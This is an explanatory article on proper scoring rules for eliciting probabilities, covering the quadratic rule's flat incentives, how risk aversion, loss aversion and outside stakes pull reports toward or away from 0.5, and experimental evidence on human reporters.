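# Hedging, conservatism and risk attitudes under scoring rules: people and language models as reporters

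## What is a scoring rule, and what counts as hedging or conservatism?

A scoring rule is a formula for paying or grading someone who states a probability, based on that probability and what then happens. Weather forecasters needed such formulas early, because a forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day and so can't be graded by counting hits and misses. Brier published the best-known formula in a meteorological journal in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in the 1970s researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology turned such rules into a general method for assessing forecasts.

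Economists mostly use scoring rules to learn what people believe. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of the methods, gives the example of a bargaining experiment in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the proposal. A proposer can be generous out of altruism or out of fear that a low offer will be rejected, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the proposal alone. The proposer's estimate of the probability of rejection would help distinguish the two motives, provided she reports it truthfully.

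### From a flat fee to a proper rule

A forecaster is asked for the probability that it will rain tomorrow. Her belief, p, is the probability she holds, and her report, r, is the probability she states. We call her the reporter, and we use the same term for a language model answering the same question.

If her employer pays a flat $10 for the forecast, she earns $10 whether she reports 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1. She has no financial reason to tell the truth or to check the radar first. People often answer honestly anyway, and how much payment by results improves on that is an open question. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, list an experiment by Offerman and Sonnemans in which a standard scoring rule did no better than a flat fee. A method is incentive compatible if the truthful report is the best choice for a reporter with the preferences that the designer assumed. *Do We Need Complex Incentives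 for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison of several methods by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, whose results suggest that incentive-compatible methods do not always yield better data than simply asking.

Paying her r if it rains and 1 − r if it stays dry gives the most to a confident, correct forecast, but it still doesn't make honesty her best choice. If her belief is 0.8, an honest report earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.80. Whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not, she earns the most on average by reporting 1.

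A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Write S(r, 1) for the payment if the event happens and S(r, 0) for the payment if it does not. A reporter with belief p then expects to earn

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report gives a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states the definition for forecasts of any kind, including quantities such as rainfall, but a single yes-or-no event is enough for what follows.

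### The quadratic rule and its flat top

The quadratic scoring rule, a rescaled version of Brier's formula, pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. In other words, the reporter starts with 1 and loses the squared distance between her report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Her expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]
= 1 − p + 2pr − r²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

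The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and reduces the score at every other report. So the truthful report is the only one that maximizes the score, whatever the belief, and the rule is strictly proper. Healy reaches the same result by setting the derivative with respect to the report to zero. Multiplying all the payments by a positive number, or adding a fixed sum to them, doesn't change which report is best, so an experimenter can express the score in any currency.

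For a reporter whose belief is 0.8, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The truthful report has the highest expected score, but only by a small margin. Misreporting lowers the expected score by exactly (r − p)², so an error of 0.1 lowers it by 0.01 and an error of 0.05 by only 0.0025. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, ran an experiment using the binarized scoring rule, in which these same scores set the chance of winning a prize, in this case $8. A participant who knew that the probability was 0.8 and reported 0.7 lowered her overall chance of winning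 from 84 to 83 percent, which cost her eight cents on average.

Gneiting and Raftery write that scoring rules encourage careful assessment as well as honesty, but the quadratic rule rewards careful assessment more. Suppose a reporter has a belief of 0.5, which scores 0.75 if she states it, and a look at the radar would move her belief to either 0.8 or 0.2. In both cases a truthful report then scores 0.84 on average, so looking raises her expected score by 0.09. That is nine times what she would lose by shading a belief of 0.8 down to 0.7.

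Switching to another formula would not remove the flatness. Schlag and colleagues prove that any other rule whose payments stay within the same range gives a weaker incentive for truth than the quadratic rule near at least one belief. Healy explains that how fast the loss grows as the report moves away from the truth depends on a curvature, and that the total curvature across all beliefs is limited when payments lie between 0 and 1. The quadratic rule reaches that limit and spreads the curvature evenly, so a rule that is steeper around 0.8 has to be flatter somewhere else. An experimenter can raise the stakes instead. If a perfect score is worth $100, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 costs the reporter a dollar on average. But larger sums may also change how she treats risk, and the proof above assumes that she cares only about her average payment.

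### Hedging is a choice, conservatism is a pattern

The two middle columns of the table show the reporter's score in each outcome, and she might care about the gap between them as well as the average. If she reports 0.8, she gets 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, a gap of 0.60. A report of 0.7 narrows the gap to 0.40, and a report of 0.5 removes it, because she then gets 0.75 either way. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, regards this as the central problem with the quadratic rule, since a risk-averse person can remove the risk by reporting equal probabilities, from which the experimenter learns nothing.

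Hedging means choosing a report that differs from one's belief in order to make payoffs more equal across outcomes. Conservatism means reporting a probability closer to 0.5 than the known or best-supported one, whatever the cause. An observer can identify conservatism from data without knowing what the reporter was thinking. Hedging often produces conservatism, but so do several other things, and much confusion in this area comes from treating conservatism as proof of hedging.

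The literature does not distinguish these terms as sharply as this text does. Gneiting and Raftery use "hedging" for any departure from belief that improves the expected score under a badly designed rule, and in one of their examples the forecaster does best by claiming certainty, not by moving toward the middle. Danz and colleagues use "center-biased" for reports that are called conservative here. Psychologists have long used "conservatism" more narrowly, for a failure to change one's belief enough when evidence arrives. Here it is called conservative updating, and it is one possible cause of conservative reports.

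### How a known 0.8 becomes a reported 0.7

A reporter might give an event a probability of 0.7 even though she knows the probability is 0.8, or has enough information to work that out. This has at least five possible explanations.

She may be risk averse, meaning she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. She may then be willing to give up 0.01 of expected score to shrink the gap between outcomes by a third.

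A reporter may have a stake in the event she is forecasting. If she has already bet on rain and is risk-averse, she can shift some of her pay to the dry day by reporting a lower probability of rain. Schlag and colleagues cite proofs that no proper scoring rule exists once the reporter has such a stake. They also describe a dice experiment by Armantier and Treich in which people who could bet on the event as well as forecast it bet more on likelier events, and reported lower probabilities than people who could not bet. The evidence is mixed, though. Blanco and colleagues found that a sizable number of people hedged in a simple coordination game, where the opportunity was obvious, but not in a more complicated game. An experimenter can largely remove the motive to hedge by paying for either the bet or the forecast, chosen at random. Hedging can also occur without conservatism, because a stake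 can push reports away from 0.5. For example, someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and stands to gain a lot from rain hedges by reporting less than 0.3.

Her belief itself may be 0.7. Suppose one urn has four red balls out of five and another has one red ball out of five. An experimenter picks an urn by a fair coin toss and draws a red ball from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a 0.8 chance that the ball came from the mostly red urn. A reporter who moves only from 0.5 to 0.7 has updated conservatively, and if she then reports 0.7, she is telling the truth. The scoring rule has elicited her actual belief, and changing how she is paid would not directly address her mistake.

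The reporter may be confused about the question or the payment. Schlag and colleagues point out that she has to understand both what the incentive scheme implies and how her own sense of likelihood translates into a number. Healy describes an experiment with Kagel in which pairs of participants had to agree on a report by chat. On a question whose right answer was 50 percent, one participant insisted that heads is always more likely, and the pair settled on 55 percent. Such confusion can push a report in any direction, but across many reporters it still tends to pull the average toward the middle when the true probability is high or low, because there is more room for error on one side than on the other. If four reporters in five state 0.8 and the fifth picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, the average report is about 0.74.

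Finally, the incentives may be too weak to matter. A loss of 0.01 gives a reporter little reason to avoid a round number, correct a clumsy slider, or override a feeling that 0.8 sounds overconfident. Weak incentives explain why a slight influence from some other source can shift a report, but not the direction of the shift, since from a belief of 0.8, reports of 0.7 and 0.9 lose the same expected score. Danz and colleagues show how tempting a shift can be for a reporter with a belief of 0.99. Reporting 0.89 raises her chance of the prize from 2 to 21 percent if the unlikely outcome occurs and lowers it from 99.99 to 98.79 percent if the likely one does. Her overall chance again falls by one percentage point.

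### Induced probabilities and calibration

All five explanations produce the same report of 0.7. To tell them apart, an experimenter would like to compare the report with the belief, which nobody can observe. Experimenters usually substitute an induced probability, an objective chance that they give to the reporter, so that they know the truthful report in advance. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, participants learned that a computer would select the red urn with a stated chance, such as eight in ten, and reported the probability of the red urn before seeing any draws from it. Conservative updating can't explain an error in this first report, because participants had no evidence to update on. They reported again after each of two draws, and conservative updating is a possible explanation for errors in those reports.

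The method has drawbacks. Schlag and colleagues note that asking people for a number they have just heard can be trivial, and Healy thinks it may seem suspicious. Having people compute the probability from evidence avoids this, but their reasoning errors may then add to the distortions from the payment rule or mask them. People may also treat the odds of an urn differently from a hunch about an election or another player's next move. Schlag and colleagues still consider direct induction the least problematic benchmark available. They think an elicitation method must be able to recover known probabilities, though this may not be enough to validate it.

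Outside the laboratory there is usually no induced probability, so researchers use calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A reporter is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the events to which she gives 0.7 happen. If 80 percent of those events happen, and only 20 percent of the events to which she gives 0.3, her reports are conservative. Calibration can only be judged from many forecasts and their outcomes. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

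Calibration also compares reports with outcomes, regardless of what the reporter believes. Schlag and colleagues warn that two errors can cancel. Suppose certain events happen 70 percent of the time, and an overconfident reporter believes the chance is 80 percent but hedges by reporting 70 percent. She is then perfectly calibrated, although her belief is wrong and her report misstates it.

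## Why does risk aversion move the best report toward 0.5?

A reporter who believes 0.8 and states 0.7 gives up 0.01 of expected score, but she may still be better off if she cares about more than her average payment. Expected utility theory is the standard way to work out how far her report should move from her belief. A utility function, u, gives the value she places on each sum of money. She chooses the report with the highest expected utility, the average of those values weighted by her belief. If u is a straight line, she is risk neutral and the truthful report is still her best choice. If each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, u is concave and she is risk averse.

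### Weighing a dollar in each outcome

Under the quadratic rule, the reporter maximizes

p × u(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × u(1 − r²).

When she raises her report slightly, her payoff if the event happens grows at the rate 2(1 − r), and her payoff if it does not shrinks at the rate 2r. At the best report the gain and the loss balance, once she has weighted each by its probability and by the value of a little more money in that outcome:

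p × u′(payoff if the event happens) × 2(1 − r) = (1 − p) × u′(payoff if it does not) × 2r.

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value to her of one more dollar at a given payoff. Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(payoff if the event happens)/u′(payoff if it does not)].

The left side is the odds she states. The first factor on the right is the odds she believes, which are 4 to 1 at a belief of 0.8. The second is how much an extra dollar is worth to her if the event happens, divided by how much it is worth if the event doesn't happen. For a risk-neutral reporter this ratio is always 1, so she states the odds she believes. A risk-averse reporter who states more than 0.5 earns more if the event happens, so an extra dollar is worth less to her in that case. This makes the ratio less than 1, so she states lower odds than she believes.

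A risk-averse reporter's best report lies strictly between 0.5 and her belief, unless she believes exactly 0.5 or is certain. At 0.5 she bears no risk, and a small step toward her belief raises her expected score in proportion to the step while adding almost no risk. At the truthful report her expected score is flat, so a small step back toward 0.5 barely lowers it but narrows the gap between her payoffs in proportion to the step. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove this result about the best report for every smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, and for every risk-averse utility function. They also prove that a more risk-averse reporter moves closer to 0.5.

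A risk seeker, who values each extra dollar more than the last, moves her report away from 0.5. The ratio is above 1 when she reports more than 0.5, so she overstates her odds. According to Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Winkler and Murphy worked out both cases for the quadratic rule in 1970.

### What a belief of 0.8 becomes

To get numbers we need a particular utility function. A common choice is u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a measures risk aversion. It has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that adding the same sum to every payoff doesn't change the reporter's choices. Let b be the prize for a perfect score. Her two payoffs then differ by b(2r − 1), the ratio of marginal utilities is e^(−ab(2r − 1)), and taking logarithms gives

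logit r = logit p − ab(2r − 1),

where logit means the logarithm of the odds. Only the product ab matters. The equation has no neat solution, but a computer solves it easily. At a belief of 0.8 and ab = 1, the best report is about 0.72. The payoffs then differ by 0.44 of the prize, so a dollar if the event happens is worth 0.64 of a dollar if it does not. That turns believed odds of 4 into stated odds of about 2.6.

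The second column of the table expresses ab in more familiar terms, as the guaranteed share of the prize that the reporter values as much as a coin flip for the whole prize.

| ab | Sure share equal in value to a coin flip | Best report at belief 0.6 | Best report at belief 0.8 | Best report at belief 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
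| 2 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Bickel considers such distortions minor in many situations. He scaled the payments so that a perfect forecast earned one unit and a forecast of 0.5 earned nothing. The largest distortion was about 0.20 when the reporter's risk tolerance, 1/a, was one unit, and less than 0.04 when it was ten units. But he also cites a calculation by Murphy and Winkler with a different utility function, in which a reporter with a belief of 0.9 would report about 0.64.

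The reporter gains little by choosing the best report over the truthful one. At ab = 1 and a prize of $10, the truthful report of 0.8 is worth as much to her as a sure $8.08, and the best report is worth as much as a sure $8.17. To find the best report, she must solve an equation that, as Bickel remarks, people are unlikely to solve reliably without a computer, and a gain of nine cents gives her little reason to try. The theory therefore identifies the best report but gives less reason to expect that people will find it.

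Another scoring rule would help only slightly. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment rises with the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Bickel found that risk aversion usually distorts reports least under this rule, when the rules being compared are scaled to match each other's payments for a perfect forecast and for a forecast of 0.5. With that scaling, the reporter who states 0.72 under the quadratic rule would state 0.73 under the logarithmic one. But the logarithmic rule's penalties grow without limit as the report approaches 0. Palfrey and Wang, who used it in an experiment, accepted only reports between 0.1 and 0.9.

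The pull toward 0.5 also depends on asking a yes-or-no question. Suppose a reporter believes that three candidates each have a one-third chance of winning. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that she tells the truth if the experimenter asks for all three probabilities together, because her payoff is then the same whoever wins. If the experimenter asks only whether the first candidate will win, she raises her report toward 0.5. At ab = 1 she would report about 0.39, and three such answers would add up to 1.16. With unequal beliefs and more than two outcomes, risk aversion compresses the ratios between the reported probabilities, but it need not move each of them toward an equal share. In one of their examples, the reporter believes an outcome has probability 0.30 but reports 0.347, which is past the equal share of one third.

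### Larger prizes can make the distortion worse

The quadratic rule gives only a weak incentive for precision. Enlarging the prize to strengthen that incentive makes a reporter with constant absolute risk aversion report closer to 0.5. Doubling the prize doubles ab, and a reporter who stated 0.72 before now states 0.67. Misreporting now lowers her expected payoff by more, but the gap between her payoffs has also doubled, and her dislike of a gap grows more than proportionately with its size.

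The effect of larger stakes depends on the shape of the utility function. Suppose that the value of a payoff is its square root, and that the reporter ignores any other money she has. With payoffs from 0 to 1, her best report at a belief of 0.8 is about 0.74. It is still about 0.74 if the maximum payoff is $100, because multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies every utility by 10, which leaves the ranking of reports unchanged. This utility function has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that the reporter's attitude to a gamble depends on its size relative to what she has. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that larger stakes increase the shading if relative risk aversion rises with the payoff, reduce it if relative risk aversion falls, and have no effect if it is constant.

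Her report also depends on how much other money she considers along with the prize. If the square-root reporter also receives a fee equal to the full prize and considers the two sums together, her report rises from 0.74 to 0.77. If the other money is ten times the prize, her report is almost 0.80. Someone who judged every small payment against her lifetime wealth would hardly hedge at all, so laboratory stakes can produce large distortions only if the reporter considers the experiment's payments more or less in isolation.

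### Many beliefs fit one report

An experimenter who sees a report of 0.72 would like to work backward to the belief. Solving the same equation for the belief gives

logit p = logit r + ab(2r − 1).

A report of 0.72 corresponds to a belief of 0.8 if the reporter is risk averse with ab = 1, 0.72 if they are risk neutral (ab = 0), and about 0.62 if they are risk seeking with ab = −1. Some belief fits the report for every value of ab, so the experimenter can't tell from the report alone whether the reporter is cautious about money or holds a cautious opinion about the event. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs more information, such as an induced probability or a separate measurement of the reporter's risk attitude.

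Asking for a second report at a different prize can sometimes reveal risk aversion. A risk-neutral reporter who believes the probability is 0.72 reports 0.72 at any prize, while one with constant absolute risk aversion reports closer to 0.5 as the prize grows. But a reporter with square-root utility and no other money is risk-averse and still gives the same report at any prize, so an unchanged report doesn't prove risk neutrality.

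Risk aversion could make reports look better calibrated than the beliefs behind them. Nyarko and Schotter had people play simple games repeatedly, and Palfrey and Wang later paid new participants to predict the moves. Forecasts under proper scoring rules seemed better calibrated than those under the rule that simply pays r or 1 − r, and Palfrey and Wang argued that the proper rules had produced better forecasts. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that the participants may have overreacted to recent moves, and that risk aversion may then have shrunk their exaggerated beliefs to reasonable-looking reports. They offer this only as a theoretical possibility.

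A group's average belief is easier to recover than an individual's belief. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show how an experimenter who knows the distribution of risk attitudes in a population can recover the average belief from a large number of reports, even without knowing each person's risk attitude.

### Reports of exactly 0.5

However risk averse she is, a reporter with a smooth utility function never reports exactly 0.5 unless she believes it. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example that can suggest otherwise. An analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. The truthful report pays 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. If she is risk averse enough, she prefers the sure 75 to the truthful report, but she would do better still with a report somewhere between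 the two. With constant absolute risk aversion, she is indifferent between 0.5 and 0.75 when ab, her coefficient of risk aversion times the maximum payment of 100, is about 2.3. Her best report is then about 0.63.

Loss aversion can move the reporter's best report all the way to 0.5. A loss-averse person judges payoffs against a reference point and feels a shortfall more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose the reference point is 0.75, the payoff she can guarantee by reporting 0.5, and that losses count twice as much as gains. For reports above 0.5, she gains if the event happens and loses if it does not, and her best report satisfies r/(1 − r) = p/[2(1 − p)]. A belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.67. For any belief between one third and two thirds, the best report is exactly 0.5, because any move away from 0.5 risks a loss that counts double and the chance of a gain is too small to make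 up for it. Her exact belief can't be recovered from a report of 0.5, since every belief in that range leads to the same report. This result depends on the reference point. If she measures every payoff from zero, the rule never produces a loss and loss aversion has no effect.

Probability weighting works on the other half of the calculation. In rank-dependent utility, a theory that many economists prefer to expected utility as a description of behavior, people replace probabilities with decision weights. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, uses a weighting function from Tversky and Kahneman that raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones:

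W(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.6, a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of about 0.60. Someone who values money linearly but weights probabilities this way reports 0.60, because she uses the weight instead of her belief to calculate the expected score. At a belief of 0.6 she reports exactly 0.5, because the weight on the better payoff is below one half whichever outcome her report favors. She looks strongly risk averse in an experimenter's data even though her utility function is linear.

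Some reporters may consider a range of probabilities possible instead of having a single one in mind. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, covers a reporter who judges each report by its lowest expected payment over that range. Under the quadratic rule, she reports the probability in her range closest to 0.5. If she thinks the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.9, she reports 0.6, and if her range includes 0.5, she reports 0.5.

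### A stake in the event

So far the only money that depends on the event has been the payment for the forecast. Now let the reporter receive an extra sum, k, if the event happens, perhaps because she has bet on it. The best report still balances marginal utilities, but the payoff if the event happens now includes k. With constant absolute risk aversion the condition becomes

logit r = logit p − ab(2r − 1) − ak.

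The last term is the hedge against her bet, and it lowers her report when k is positive. For example, if her belief is 0.8 and ab = 1, she reports 0.72 without a stake. If she also stands to win twice the prize when the event happens, she reports 0.40 and so appears to think the event unlikely. If she instead stands to win twice the prize when the event does not happen, she reports 0.93.

So a risk-averse reporter with an outside stake in the event can exaggerate, and her report can even fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from her belief, because reporting 0.5 equalizes the forecasting payments but not her total wealth. The two motives can also cancel. If she believes the event has a 0.8 probability and would receive 0.6 of the prize from elsewhere if it doesn't happen, a truthful report of 0.8 gives her the same total in both outcomes and is her best choice.

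An experimenter who doesn't know about the stake can't allow for it. Two reporters with the same belief and utility function give different reports if one has placed a bet, but the experimenter has to pay both by the same formula. This is the intuition behind the impossibility proofs that Schlag and colleagues cite. Risk neutrality solves the problem, because a fixed outside sum then doesn't affect which report pays best.

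### Rules for reporters whose risk aversion is known

If the experimenter knows the reporter's utility function, she can correct for risk aversion by paying, for each score, the amount of money whose utility equals that score. The reporter's expected utility then equals the expected score, which is highest when the reporter tells the truth. Carvalho credits this idea to Winkler (1969). For the square-root reporter, the payment is the square of the score, so a report of 0.8 pays about 0.92 or 0.13 instead of 0.96 or 0.36.

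Carvalho also gives an example of a rule that fails for a risk-neutral reporter but works for a risk-averse one. If a reporter's utility is the logarithm of money, the corrected logarithmic scoring rule pays her r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. This payment leads a risk-neutral reporter to claim certainty, but the log-utility reporter states her true belief because her fear of ending up with almost nothing exactly offsets that temptation.

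To make this correction, the experimenter has to know the reporter's utility function. With constant absolute risk aversion and payments between 0 and 1, the corrected payment for a score s is −(1/a) × ln[1 − s(1 − e^(−a))]. Suppose the experimenter assumes a = 1 but the reporter is risk neutral. At a belief of 0.8, her best report is then about 0.90, so the correction creates an error of 0.10, away from 0.5. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that measurements of a person's risk aversion are always noisy, and that her emotional state can change it. Carvalho adds that knowing the utility function is not enough if the reporter also weights probabilities, because she then reports her decision weights. The experimenter also needs her weighting function to recover her belief.

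Liu and Saona describe all the proper rules for a reporter with known constant absolute risk aversion a. They replace each payment s with e^(−as), and the reporter minimizes its expected value. For any given report, that expected value is a straight line in her belief. A rule is proper exactly when these lines lie on or above a positive concave curve, each touching it at the belief that matches the report. In the risk-neutral case, the reporter maximizes her expected payment, and the lines touch a convex curve from below.

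They then look for the rule that makes research most worthwhile to the reporter when payments must lie between 0 and 1. The best rule is a simple bet. Its payment depends only on the outcome and on whether the report is above or below the prior, the probability before any research. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and research would move her probability to 0.75 or 0.25. The best rule pays 1 if the outcome is on the side she reported and 0 otherwise. For a risk-neutral reporter, the research is worth 0.25, compared with 0.0625 under the quadratic rule. Moderate risk aversion can raise this value slightly, to about 0.263 when a is ln 2, but the value falls toward zero as risk aversion becomes extreme.

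This rule is only weakly proper. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.75 earns the same from reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, so she has no reason to lie but also no reason to be exact. The rule is more useful to an investor who wants the research done than to an experimenter who needs to distinguish 0.72 from 0.8.

An experimenter who knows only an upper limit on reporters' risk aversion can still limit misreporting by making the payments smaller. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for any proper rule and reporters with constant absolute risk aversion below that limit, small enough payments keep every misreport within any chosen tolerance. Their method also shows that the reporter chooses her report r as if she were minimizing the sum of two terms. The first is the payment scale b times the expected score of someone who believes r and reports it, which for the quadratic rule is lowest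 at 0.5. The second is 1/a, where a is her risk aversion, times the relative entropy between r and her belief. Relative entropy measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it is zero when she reports her belief. As b shrinks, the second term dominates and the report moves to her belief.

Under the quadratic rule, keeping misreports within 0.01 requires an ab of about 0.1. If a $10 prize gives ab = 1, the prize has to fall to about $1. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 then costs the reporter only one cent on average, so the smaller prize reduces hedging but also removes most of the incentive to report carefully. For a reporter with square-root utility and no other money, shrinking the prize doesn't reduce hedging at all.

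Liu and Saona show that no rule with fixed money payments can elicit exact probabilities from reporters with every degree of risk aversion. An extremely risk-averse reporter considers only the worse of her two payoffs. If that payoff varied with the report, she would choose the report where it was highest, whatever she believed, so it has to be the same for every report other than 0 or 1. Apart from those two reports, the only rules that give no reporter a reason to misreport either ignore the report or pay a higher sum when the outcome she called more likely occurs and a lower sum when it doesn't. The experimenter then learns at most which side of 0.5 her belief is on. To get exact probabilities from reporters whose risk attitudes are unknown, the experimenter has to pay them in chances of winning a fixed prize.

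## Do people paid by the quadratic rule report closer to 0.5?

People paid by the quadratic rule usually do report closer to 0.5, even though hedging may be worth only a few cents to them. When the known probability is 0.8, the average report has ranged from almost 0.8 to about 0.6, depending on how much money is at stake and how hard the probability is to work out.

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, used the quadratic rule to pay 93 people for reports on events with known probabilities between 0.05 and 1. Participants reported 0.5 in 15.3 percent of cases, compared with the 5 percent expected from truthful reporting. The tendency was stronger in a later experiment at the University of Amsterdam. The 45 participants paid by the ordinary quadratic rule could earn between €3 and €15, and a report of 0.5 guaranteed them €12. They reported exactly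 0.5 in 40 percent of cases, and in 62 percent of cases when the true probability was about 0.45 or 0.55.

Small payments had produced almost no distortion in an earlier experiment. In *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) paid 21 people up to 1.25 guilders (about 56 US cents) for each of a series of forecasts. They measured how each person responded to the same payments when the odds were known, and used this to infer the belief behind each report. The report was within 5 percentage points of the inferred belief in 79 percent of cases. Many small payments add up to a fairly predictable total, so a participant who thinks about the total has little risk to hedge.

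### Tenfold pay in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, varied the payments. They recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where their budget allowed large incentives. In the control group, a perfect forecast paid 4,000 CFA francs, then about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. A third group saw the tenfold payments and chose as if those payments were real, but received a flat 3,000 francs.

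Each participant judged 30 events that depended on a roll of two ten-sided dice. The task did not explicitly mention beliefs or probabilities. Participants chose from a table with 149 rows, each showing one payment if the event happened and another if it did not. Every row corresponded to a report under the quadratic rule, and the middle row paid the same either way. At the end, the experimenter drew one of the 30 events at random and paid everyone for that event alone.

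Armantier and Treich summarized each group's reports with a curve:

report = exp[−(−ln a)^(1 − b) × (−ln P)^b].

P is the known probability, a is the point where the curve crosses the line of truthful reports, and b is the slope at that point. The slope is 1 if reports are truthful and 0 if they don't depend on P. The table gives the estimated slopes for the simplest events and the typical reports those slopes imply. The last four rows are for groups that could also gain or lose money on the event.

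| Group | Slope | Typical report at 0.2 | Typical report at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Tenfold pay | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Tenfold pay, imagined | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Side bet that pays double | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Side bet that pays fourfold | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

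Raising pay tenfold moved reports much closer to 0.5. By reporting 0.61 instead of 0.8, a participant in the higher-paid group cut the gap between her two possible payments from 24,000 francs to about 8,600. This cost her about 1,500 francs on average, roughly half of what control participants earned.

### How much of the pull is risk aversion?

Higher pay moved people's reports further from the truth, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they misreported because precision wasn't worth the trouble. Weak incentives therefore can't explain the difference between the groups. Random error doesn't explain it either, because the group with imagined payments gave the noisiest and least conservative reports, while the tenfold group was slightly less noisy than the control group.

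The most extreme reports show the same pattern. Two of the ten simplest events had probabilities of 3 and 5 percent, and none had a probability above 90 percent, so a truthful participant would have given two reports below 7 percent or above 93 percent. Participants gave an average of 2.1 such reports with imagined payments, 1.1 in the control group and 0.02 with tenfold pay.

Risk aversion also predicts roughly the right size of change. If a person with constant absolute risk aversion reports 0.74 when her belief is 0.8, her coefficient of risk aversion times the prize, ab, is about 0.75. She would value a coin flip for the prize at 41 percent of the prize, which is moderate caution. Multiplying the prize by ten raises ab to 7.5 and lowers her best report to 0.57. Under constant relative risk aversion, her report would stay at 0.74. The observed report was 0.61, much closer to 0.57 than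 to 0.74. Armantier and Treich conclude that relative risk aversion rose with the payoff, and they note that Andersen, Fountain, Harrison and Rutström reached the same conclusion in an experiment with payments of up to $100.

This is still indirect evidence. The value of 0.75 comes from the control group's reports, so it can't also be evidence that risk aversion caused those reports. The change with higher pay is a better test, because other explanations don't predict it.

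Risk aversion can't account for another of their results. The 30 events consisted of three sets with the same ten probabilities. For example, an event with a probability of 25 percent appeared in these forms:

- the two dice, read as a number from 1 to 100, show 25 or less;
- the sum of the two dice is between 2 and 6;
- a coin toss selects either a range of 8 numbers or a range of 42 numbers, and the dice show a number in the selected range.

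In the control group, the typical report at a probability of 0.8 was 0.74 for simple events, 0.70 for those with the coin toss and 0.68 for sums. The payments were identical, so someone who maximized expected utility and could work out the odds would have given the same answer each time. Armantier and Treich suggest that the differences reflect ambiguity aversion, a dislike of odds that feel uncertain. Participants who couldn't work out the odds of a sum may also have guessed near 0.5. On average, participants put 0.77 sums out of ten on the wrong side of one half, compared with 0.42 simple events out of ten.

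At ordinary stakes, the difficulty of the question affected reports about as much as the money did. When the probability was 0.8, the typical report was 0.78 with imagined payments and 0.74 with real payments at the control level. Asking about a sum instead of a simple event lowered it by another 0.06. Hedging was clearly the larger influence only when payments were ten times the control level.

### Bonuses and side bets

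Two groups received a bonus if the event happened, which gives a risk-averse reporter a reason to lower her report. With a bonus of 2,000 francs, she should report truthfully when her belief is 0.25, because that report pays 2,000 francs more if the event does not happen. With a bonus of 8,000 francs, she should understate every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Reports moved in the predicted direction for likely events, but too little when the bonus was large. At a probability of 0.8, with the same ab of 0.75, the theory predicts reports of 0.68 and, with the large bonus, 0.48. The typical reports were 0.69 and 0.64. Reports matched the true probability at about 0.43 and 0.39, and the bonus had no obvious effect on reports for the least likely events. Many participants may have noticed that they could insure themselves but not worked out how much insurance they needed.

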